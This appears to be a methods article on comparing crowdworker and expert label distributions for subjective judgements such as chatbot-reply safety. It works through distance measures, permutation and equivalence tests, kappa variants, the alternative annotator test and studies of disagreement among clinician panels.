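# Do Screened Crowdworkers Reproduce Expert Label Distributions on Subjective Judgements?

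## What would it mean for a crowd to reproduce expert judgements?

Companies and researchers who build AI systems depend on people to label data. A labeller reads a piece of text, such as a chatbot's reply, and judges whether it is, for example, safe, hateful or warm. Developers use the labels to train or test their systems. Professionals trained in the subject are scarce and expensive, so much of the work goes to crowdworkers, people without that training who are recruited and paid through online platforms. When each item has one right answer, it is fairly simple to tell whether crowdworkers' labels can replace experts'. It is harder with subjective judgements, where careful, informed people can disagree without any of them being wrong.

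In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he has felt low since losing his job and has stopped taking his antidepressants. The chatbot sympathises and suggests regular sleep and a daily walk, but doesn't mention the antidepressants or a doctor. Ten crowdworkers and five psychiatrists independently judge whether the reply is safe. Six of the crowdworkers call it unsafe and four call it safe, while all five psychiatrists call it unsafe.

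Each group has produced a label distribution, meaning the shares of its members who gave each possible label. The crowd's is 60% unsafe and 40% safe, and the psychiatrists' is 100% unsafe. Anyone building a dataset from these fifteen answers has to decide how to record them. A soft label keeps a set of probabilities (0.6 unsafe, 0.4 safe). A hard label keeps a single answer, usually the majority's or an expert's, which here would be "unsafe" for either group. If the builders treat the psychiatrists' answer as correct and score workers or models against it, it becomes a gold label. The psychiatrists are an expert panel, several people with professional training who label the same items independently. The crowdworkers probably passed some screening, which is any step that admits, rejects or removes workers based on their record, answers or behaviour. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey,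 Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) mentions two common forms, reviewing workers' past tasks and testing workers before they begin.

### Verdict, spread and population

The crowd matched the experts' majority verdict, since most of each group said "unsafe", but not their distribution of labels, since two workers in five passed a reply that no psychiatrist would pass. A third group, the target population, may not have been asked at all. These are the people whose judgements the exercise is supposed to represent, such as the chatbot's adult users in one country or people who have taken antidepressants. If 60% of the target population would call the reply unsafe, the crowd has matched it exactly and the panel has missed it by 40 percentage points.

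Changing a few answers changes which of these the crowd achieves:

| Expert panel | Crowd | Target population | Verdict of the panel | Spread of the panel | Spread of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unsafe, 0 safe | 6 unsafe, 4 safe | 60% unsafe | matched | missed by 40 points | matched |
| 3 unsafe, 2 safe | 6 unsafe, 4 safe | 30% unsafe | matched | matched | missed by 30 points |
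| 3 unsafe, 2 safe | 4 unsafe, 6 safe | 40% unsafe | missed | missed by 20 points | matched |

The crowd and the panel reach the same majority verdict in the top row and opposite verdicts in the bottom row, yet their distributions are closer in the bottom row. A study that counts matching majorities would therefore rank the top row's crowd higher, and a study that measures the distance between distributions would reverse that ranking.

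Groups this small are also a poor guide to the people they come from. If four in five of all psychiatrists would call the reply unsafe, five picked at random would still be unanimous about one time in three. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, looked at how many raters it takes for the shares choosing each label to settle. They had 10, 20 and 30 workers label each sentence of medical text, and the overall shares looked the same with 20 and 30 but different with 10. In further experiments the lowest stable number was 15, though they expected it to vary with the subject. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ask for dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds, from the population of interest. Fifteen is roughly the point where adding workers of the same kind stops changing the shares, but stable shares from a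 crowd can still be a poor estimate of any other group's. Using many raters can also mean labelling few items. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite, by Sap and co-authors, gathered 641 raters but had them label only 15 examples.

Most datasets record one label per item and not the spread of expert judgements, partly for historical reasons. A single expert could label the small datasets of earlier decades. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) recounts that larger projects typically collected two or three expert labels per item and then reduced them to one gold label. Crowdsourcing spread because it was faster and cost a fraction as much, helped by a 2008 study by Snow and co-authors whose data became widely used in the field. Most projects kept the assumption that each item has one preferred answer. Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption. Their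 list of seven myths about labelling includes "disagreement is bad" and "experts are better", and they argued that a split among workers can show which sentences are vague. In one of their tasks, naming the relation that a medical sentence expresses between two terms, the experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences, and the most popular answer among 30 crowdworkers covered 95% of that agreement. This is good evidence that a crowd can reproduce the answers experts agree on, but it does not show whether the crowd split in the same proportions as the experts on the other 70% of sentences. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) later proposed the term in its title because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that the prevailing approach still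 treats disagreement as noise.

### Error, ambiguity and opinion

The four workers who called the reply safe might have had four different reasons. The first meant to click the other button. The second followed instructions that covered harmful statements but did not mention harmful omissions. The third noticed that the man never said whether his doctor had agreed to him stopping his medication, and gave the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. The fourth understood the instructions and the item, but thinks a chatbot should not press people about their medication. The first worker made an error, the second and third faced ambiguities in the instructions and the item, and the fourth holds a different opinion.

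Only the error should be removed from the data. A mistaken click carries no information about what the worker thinks of the reply, so removing it brings the distribution closer to what the group believes, while removing an opinion moves it further away. Suppose the person running the project decides that all four dissenters are unreliable and drops them. The crowd's labels are now split 6 to 0 and match the psychiatrists perfectly, though nobody has changed their mind. Dropping only the worker who misclicked leaves 6 to 3, and correcting the misclick gives 7 to 3. Discarding raters does not resolve ambiguity. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions or supply the missing context and ask again. If no further context exists, the split accurately records that the item supports two readings. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur, which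 a rater cannot classify as hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it.

Project managers often misread disagreement among workers. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and co-authors in which managers treated all low agreement as worker error and rejected large numbers of workers, who then went unpaid. Disagreement on that scale was more likely due to unclear instructions or insufficient data.

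All three sources turn up in real safety labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES-350, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated and for which safety experts supplied gold labels. They fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with the rules that best fitted the gold labels. Some raters had marked a reply unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. This was an error, because they had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge the reply. Others marked replies unsafe for changing the subject instead of refusing, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough. Groups of raters also differed. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in one conversation, college-educated raters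 as a group labelled this unsafe, and raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

In the examples of error and ambiguity, the gold label was "safe", so scoring workers against it would have marked both sets of raters wrong without distinguishing the two causes. Oesterling and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement from patterns in the labels and did not ask the raters, so their diagnosis may be wrong. A gap between educational groups over medical advice, for example, could reflect knowledge as much as values. The researchers also acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and opinion is blurry. A policy that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose whose idea of brotherhood counts.

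Errors are easier to isolate when raters review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. Of 878 distinct labels, 749 survived, so about one in seven was an error, and the items still had 1.5 labels each on average. When a majority of the other three annotators decided instead, only 642 survived. Some of the extra rejections must be mistakes that the original annotators missed, but others may be minority readings that the rest outvoted, which is a risk in any screening that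 judges workers by their peers. The annotators were computational linguists, and earlier raters had already disagreed on these sentence pairs, so the proportions will not carry over to crowdworkers grading chatbots, but the finding that real variation remains after errors are removed probably will.

A cheaper check is to ask the same person the same question some weeks later, on the theory that people will repeat their opinions but mostly won't repeat their slips. Harvey and colleagues suggest that this may identify good labels on subjective tasks better than agreement between raters does. They cite a count by Abercrombie and co-authors, who found the measure in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive.

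### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Whether a rater's opinion belongs in the data depends on the task. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a rule written by someone else, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, they report their own view. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. If a worker lets a private opinion override the rule on a prescriptive task, the resulting label is an error, though the same label would be valid on a descriptive task.

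To show how much the framing matters, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 UK workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, split them at random into three groups of 20, and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult and a request to set their feelings aside. A control group got the prescriptive question with a short definition of hate speech as abusive content aimed at a protected group or its members. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

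| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The low agreement figures overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers picked only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. The comparison between the groups is sound, since participants were assigned at random. The control group is the most instructive of the three. A short definition did not increase agreement among its members, who seem to have relied on their own views. The same may be true of much safety labelling. Oesterling and colleagues note that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, supply safe and unsafe labels without detailed guidelines.

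The 0.78 measures only how much the workers agreed with one another, and the experiment had no expert panel to compare them with. Workers can agree because they all followed the same bad instruction. Aroyo and Welty go further, arguing that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force raters into choices the raters may not think valid.

"Matching the experts" therefore means different things in the two kinds of task. Suppose the chatbot's developer has a written rule that any reply to a user who has stopped a prescribed medicine must advise contacting a doctor. The reply to the man with the antidepressants breaks the rule, and a worker who calls it safe has misapplied it. The experts have authority because they know the rule well, so the crowd should match their verdict. If the panel split 3 to 2, that would suggest the rule needs rewriting,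 and a crowd that split the same way would only be reflecting the fault in the rule.

Now suppose the question is whether the rater personally finds the reply safe. A psychiatrist cannot correct a worker's answer to that. The panel is just another group of people with views, and neither group has failed if their answers are distributed differently. The panel's distribution is a standard for the crowd only if psychiatrists are the target population. If the target population is the chatbot's users, the crowd should be compared with them instead, and matching the panel closely might make it a worse sample of those users.

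Much grading of AI replies depends on both expert knowledge and opinion. A psychiatrist who calls the reply unsafe is drawing on clinical knowledge of what can happen when patients stop their tablets, and also on a view of how far a chatbot should intervene. A crowdworker may be wrong about the clinical part but is as entitled as anyone to an opinion on how far the chatbot should intervene. Experts with the same training can also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to differences in professional framework. On tasks like these, a single gold label discards some of the information in the panel's ratings, so it is more informative to compare the two groups' label distributions, provided that both groups answered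 the same question.

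## How can one test whether two groups' labels match?

To compare two groups' label distributions, a researcher needs a measure of how far apart they are and a way to tell whether the gap is bigger than luck would produce. The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. With P for the crowd's distribution, Q for the panel's and x for each possible label, the formula is:

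TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the antidepressant example, the crowd split 60% unsafe to 40% safe and the panel was 100% unsafe. The shares differ by 0.4 for each label, so the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. With two labels, the distance is the gap between the two groups' shares of "unsafe" votes. With more labels, it is the smallest share of one group's votes that would have to change to match the other group. The distance doesn't depend on any order among the labels, so on a five-point scale of harm, moving a tenth of the votes from 1 to 2 counts the same as moving them from 1 to 5.

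Kullback-Leibler divergence uses the ratio between two shares instead of the difference:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly Q, the panel's distribution, would forecast labels drawn from P, the crowd's. The crowd split 60% to 40%, so if the panel had split 80% to 20%, the divergence would be 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2), or about 0.15. Swapping the two groups gives 0.13, so researchers have to state which one they treat as the forecast. A bigger problem is that the divergence is infinite if the panel never used a label that the crowd did. That happens here, because four workers chose "safe" and nobody on the actual panel did. Small panels are often unanimous, and the usual fix, replacing each zero with a small number, makes the result depend on the number chosen.

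Jensen-Shannon divergence gets around this by comparing each group with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

For the crowd and the actual panel, the midpoint is 80% unsafe and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ × (0.15 + 0.32), or about 0.24. The divergence is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1. It is hard to interpret because the same percentage-point gap can give different values. A crowd at 10% unsafe and a panel at 0% give 0.052, while a crowd at 60% and a panel at 50% give 0.007. This might suit safety work if the first objection to a reply matters more than another objection to a reply that people already dispute.

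Plank also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is uncertain about the same items that divide people. A 90–10 split and a 10–90 split have the same entropy, so two groups with opposite verdicts on every item could still get a perfect score. Total variation distance is the easiest of these measures to explain and to set a limit on, so the examples below mostly use it.

### Why the comparison has to go item by item

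Suppose the crowd and the panel each label the same 100 replies, and each group unanimously calls 50 of them unsafe and the other 50 safe. Over the whole set, both distributions are 50–50, so the distance between them is 0. But if the crowd called replies 1 to 50 unsafe and the panel called replies 51 to 100 unsafe, the groups disagreed on every reply, and the average distance per reply is 1.

Pooling can only shrink the distance, because extra "unsafe" votes on one reply cancel missing ones on another. A small pooled distance is therefore weak evidence that the groups match. Averaging the distances for individual replies can also hide disagreement, though less severely. An average distance of 0.1 could mean that the groups differ by ten percentage points on every reply, or that they match on 90 of 100 replies and give unanimous but opposite labels on the other ten. If those ten are all about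 medication, the crowd is a poor substitute for the panel on medical advice. A study should therefore report how the distances vary as well as their average.

### The distance that sampling alone produces

Suppose 60% of all eligible crowdworkers and 60% of all eligible experts would call a reply unsafe, so the true distance is 0. If a study picks five workers and three experts at random, the workers' share will be a multiple of a fifth and the experts' a multiple of a third. The shares will therefore match only if all eight people give the same label, which happens less than 2% of the time. Over repeated random samples, the distance between the shares would average 0.29.

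A good approximation is 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)), where p is the share of "unsafe" in both populations and n and m are the numbers of labels. With p at 60%:

| Crowd labels | Expert labels | Average distance from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.055 |

The average distance depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With five experts, it would be 0.17 even with an unlimited crowd. Researchers who compare a large crowd with a handful of experts therefore can't expect a distance near 0 on disputed items, however good the crowd is.

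Comparing human labels with each other can change how a result should be read. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between the labels of a group of language models and those of human annotators, on a detailed set of labels. When the researchers split the human labels into two parts and compared them, the distance was nearly as large, at 0.45. With broader categories, the models did worse by comparison, at 0.32 against 0.19 between humans. The comparison isn't exact, because splitting the human labels leaves fewer on each side, which adds some distance.

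### A permutation test

The sampling distance depends on p, which is unknown and varies from item to item. A permutation test avoids having to guess p. If workers and experts were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which group each label came from, so a researcher can shuffle the labels between the groups and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

In the antidepressant example, fifteen people gave eleven "unsafe" labels and four "safe" ones. There are 1,365 ways to distribute four "safe" labels among fifteen people, and 315 of them put the groups at least 40 percentage points apart. The p-value is 315/1,365, or 0.23, so a gap of 40 points on one reply is unremarkable with this few raters.

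To test a whole dataset, the researcher computes the average distance over all items, then shuffles the labels within each item, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recomputes the average. This shuffle is repeated several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles whose average is at least as large as the observed one. Having many items can make up for having few raters. With five workers and three experts per reply and p at 60%, sampling alone gives an average distance near 0.29. Over 100 replies, the average will rarely differ from that by more than 0.04, so an observed average of 0.35 would be good evidence of a real difference.

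This calculation assumes that each reply has its own raters. Often the same people label many replies, so one unusually strict psychiatrist shifts the panel's share on all of them. Ignoring this makes differences look more certain than they are. In that case, the shuffle should move whole people between the groups, along with all their labels. With five workers and three experts there are only 56 ways to do this, so the p-value can't fall below 1/56, or about 0.018, no matter how many replies they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which covers similar tests for evaluating AI models, found that p-values rose when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

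### Agreement within and between groups

Many studies of crowds and experts report agreement between raters instead of a distance between distributions. Two raters who call most replies safe will often agree by luck, so Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that their overall habits would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rate without looking at the items. Suppose a worker and a psychiatrist each call 60 of 100 replies unsafe, and they agree on 70. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when several raters all label every item, and Krippendorff's alpha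 when they don't, as is common with crowds. Alpha has a similar form, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Kappa drops when one label is rare. Two raters who agree on 90 replies out of 100 get a kappa of 0.80 if each calls half the replies unsafe, but 0.44 if each calls only ten unsafe. This makes it hard to compare kappas between datasets with different shares of harmful replies.

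Kappa also treats any disagreement as a failure, even when both groups are split in the same way. Suppose that half of the replies are each labelled unsafe by 80% of workers and 80% of psychiatrists, and the other half by 20% of each group. The two groups' label distributions are identical on every reply, but a randomly chosen worker and psychiatrist agree only 68% of the time, and kappa is 0.36. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) write in *Cross-replication Reliability* that journals typically expect at least 0.6, but they consider a fixed threshold unreasonable for subjective tasks.

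Their alternative is to compare agreement between two groups with agreement inside each. They first compute a cross-kappa, κx, using only pairs with one rater from each group. They then divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal kappas:

normalised κx = κx / √(κ within the crowd × κ within the panel)

In the example above, all three kappas are 0.36 and the normalised value is 1. Wong and colleagues tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, which raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had labelled separately. Three of their results show what it adds:

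| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | κx | Normalised κx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters within Mexico City agreed with one another about contentment, as did raters within Kuala Lumpur, but there was no agreement between the two cities. For awe, agreement between the cities was low mostly because agreement within each city was low. The study compared three crowds rather than a crowd and an expert panel, but the contentment result suggests that a crowd can agree internally and still disagree with experts.

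For comparing crowds with experts, Wong and colleagues suggest dividing κx by the experts' internal kappa alone. A value of 1 then means that a worker agrees with an expert as well as another expert does, and noise in the crowd's labels no longer raises the score. They also recommend comparing the two internal kappas. If the workers agree with each other much more than the experts do, they may have colluded or followed instructions that oversimplified the task. If they agree much less, the cause could be unclear instructions, poorly qualified workers or a more varied group.

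Even both checks together can miss a mismatch. Suppose 60% of experts label each reply unsafe for half of the replies, and 20% do for the rest, while the crowd's figures are 80% and 40%. The crowd is 20 points harsher on every reply, yet both internal kappas are 0.17, the cross-kappa is 0.15, and the normalised value is a high 0.92. The normalised value mainly reflects whether the two groups rank the items alike, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge when they compare it to a correlation between the groups' average scores. It is useful evidence, but it can't replace measuring the distance between the two groups on each item.

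### The alternative annotator test

Another approach is to test whether a candidate annotator matches the experts as closely as they match each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one expert at a time and check whether the candidate resembles the remaining experts at least as closely as the left-out expert does. They wanted to know when a language model can replace human annotators, but their test works for any candidate, including a crowdworker.

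Suppose four of five psychiatrists call a reply unsafe and the fifth calls it safe. When the dissenter is left out, a candidate who says "unsafe" agrees with all four remaining psychiatrists and beats the dissenter, who agrees with none of them. The same candidate ties with each of the other four. A candidate who says "safe" ties with the dissenter and loses to each of the other four.

The candidate's score against an expert is the proportion of replies on which the candidate wins or ties, and the expert's score is the proportion on which the expert wins or ties. A t-test then checks whether the candidate's score is higher than the expert's score minus a margin, ε, which allows for the candidate being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for a panel of experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The candidate passes if it beats at least half of the panel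 in this sense, after a correction for running several tests at once. The result depends heavily on the margin. In an analysis of four language models, almost all passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05.

The test needs one label per reply from the candidate, but a crowd supplies many. A researcher could enter the crowd's majority label, which tests the crowd's verdict. Or they could draw one worker at random for each reply and repeat the draw many times, which tests whether a typical worker could replace an expert. Random draws lower the score of a crowd that is more divided than the experts, but they also raise the score of one that is more unanimous around the same verdicts. Calderon and colleagues prove that a candidate who always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score, so the test does not reward a crowd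 for dissenting as often as the experts do.

The separate test for each panel member also needs many items per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs of texts each, and the individual tests were too weak to be informative. This is less of a problem with a panel of a few experts who each label 50 or 100 replies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the candidate's, and checks how much the chance-corrected agreement falls.

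A more basic objection is that the test becomes easier to pass as the experts disagree more, because the left-out expert then matches the rest of the panel less well. Suppose the experts split 50–50 on every reply, with no pattern to who gives which label. Any candidate, even a crowd that unanimously calls everything safe, would then match the rest of the panel as well as another expert does. With enough replies, that crowd would pass, although its distribution differs from the experts' by 0.5 on every reply.

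Calderon and colleagues' simulations support the objection, since more reliable annotators made the test harder to pass. But they also point out that disagreement adds noise, which makes it harder to show that the candidate is good enough. With a divided panel, the test can therefore reject a good candidate when there are few replies and pass a poor one when there are many. Calderon and colleagues advise using a smaller margin with such panels and always reporting the annotators' own agreement. Omar and colleagues use a margin that grows with human disagreement, so their test has the same weakness. In their simulations, a candidate that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but started to pass below that. They recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2, roughly what they measured among the raters of DICES-350, the chatbot conversations described earlier.

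### Showing that two groups are equivalent

The permutation test on the antidepressant reply gave a p-value of 0.23. The observed gap was 40 points, and fifteen people were too few to tell whether it was real, so the result does not show that the crowd matched the psychiatrists. A small study will usually fail to find a difference whether or not there is one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found in simulations that common designs for studies of human ratings, such as three workers and 100 items, often miss real differences. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about comparisons of AI models.

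To show that two groups match, a researcher sets a margin before collecting the labels, assumes that the groups differ by at least that much, and tests whether the data rule this out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the crowd is too far above the panel and one to rule out that it is too far below. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

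Establishing equivalence takes more labels than one might expect. Suppose 100 workers and 100 experts rate a reply, and exactly 60% of each group call it unsafe. The confidence interval for the difference still extends about 11 points either side of zero, so the study can't establish equivalence within ten points. Even with no observed gap, that would take about 130 labels from each group.

Few projects can afford 130 experts, so the test usually has to combine many items. Sampling inflates both the average distance and the average squared gap, but the squared gap is easier to correct. With two labels, the correction subtracts P(1 − P)/(n − 1) + Q(1 − Q)/(m − 1) from each item's squared gap, where P and Q are the shares of "unsafe" labels observed among n workers and m experts. The result equals the true squared gap on average. For example, if the true share is 60% in both groups, the raw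 squared gap with five workers and three experts averages 0.128, and the corrected gap averages zero. The researcher can average the corrected gaps over all items and check whether the upper confidence limit is below the square of the margin.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied equivalence testing to annotators. It replaced each human in a group with a language model in turn and measured how much Krippendorff's alpha changed. The test established equivalence on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a collection of political claims (p = 0.155). In an equivalence test, a small p-value is evidence of a match and a large one is inconclusive, so the PolitiFact result does not show that the model differed from the humans.

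Both results concern agreement, which can barely change while every distribution shifts by 20 points, as the harsher crowd in the earlier example shows. The alternative annotator test is also one-sided, so a candidate fails only by agreeing too little. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version for studies of differing perspectives, in which a candidate also fails by raising agreement too much, because that would hide the variation among annotators. A researcher needs the two-sided version to test whether a crowd reproduces the experts' spread.

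No formula supplies the margin, so researchers have to choose it themselves. If a developer blocks every reply that more than half of raters call unsafe, a ten-point error can reverse the decision when the true share is 55%, but not when it is 90%. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough for almost any crowd to pass.

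## How far do experts agree with one another?

The tests above compare a crowd with one expert panel, but a second panel from the same profession might label the same replies differently. In that case, matching the first panel would be weaker evidence that the crowd labels replies as experts in that profession would.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study mentioned earlier in which psychiatrists disagreed about AI replies, describes such a panel in the most detail. The researchers wrote 90 prompts about conditions ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts and gave each one to four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight factors, using five-point scales with a written description of each score. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales,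 rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated the replies independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

The researchers' main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(items) is the variance between replies, V(raters) is the variance that arises because some raters score higher than others overall, and V(residual) is everything else. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Every factor fell below that, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero or negative on most of them:

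| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

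Agreement was lowest on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. On a five-point scale, psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A fixed difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, even if raters never rank two replies in opposite orders. For example, three raters who gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively would get an alpha of about −0.5. The negative alpha therefore doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

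Disagreement was also high on the most dangerous subjects. On replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive categories, but in their own data the average was also 0.60 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

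In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their scores. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could discourage them. C stressed cultural context. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. B said there is no objective test for a good response.

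The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The boundaries scores support this, because C applied a rule that A rejected. The two harm factors, on which C gave the highest scores of the three, are weaker evidence. The researchers say in their methods that 5 was the best score on every factor, but in their results they take a high harm score to mean more harm. If the methods are right, C was the strictest about disclaimers and the most lenient about harm, which doesn't fit their description of C as demanding throughout.

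People's explanations of their own scores can also mislead. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to write down their criteria afterwards, then tried to make a language model imitate each expert. The model imitated seven of the nine less accurately with their criteria and a description of their background than with the description alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that some expertise is hard to put into words, and that the criteria may be partly rationalisations. The model imitated the experts poorly with or without the criteria, so the result is only a reason for caution about the interviews.

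### Other panels of clinicians

HealthBench, a medical test set that OpenAI released in 2025, draws on far more doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a part of it in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an AI reply met a written criterion. Most replies had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians passed 77% of replies, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so the corresponding kappa is only roughly 0.36. The paper also cites HealthBench's own, lower estimate that physicians agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time.

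Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement. Which physician gave the label accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and which criterion they were judging accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was case-to-case variation. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but their model had no term for the case, so the remainder must also include real differences in quality between replies.

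Other physicians had already tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty, so ambiguity in the question could be separated from uncertainty in medicine. When a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed about a reply were 2.55 times as high as for prompts with no uncertainty. When medicine had no clear answer, the odds were no higher (a ratio of 1.01). Physicians can apparently agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, but disagree when they have to guess the facts of the case. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

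OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair, but the figure is raw agreement, and the amount expected by chance depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if they approved half of the replies and 0.19 if they approved 80%.

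Three other panels rated chatbots on mental health, and their levels of agreement varied widely. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of concerning behaviour, with an ICC of 0.31, close to the figure for the factor on which the psychiatrists agreed most. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians per conversation decided whether each safety criterion applied and whether the chatbot had met it. Their alpha was 0.55, and disagreements persisted even after calibration sessions had brought their ratings closer together. The highest figure, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), in which three clinicians per conversation rated how chatbots handled suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations. This was one of the subjects on which the three psychiatrists had disagreed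 most.

### Subject, rubric or panel?

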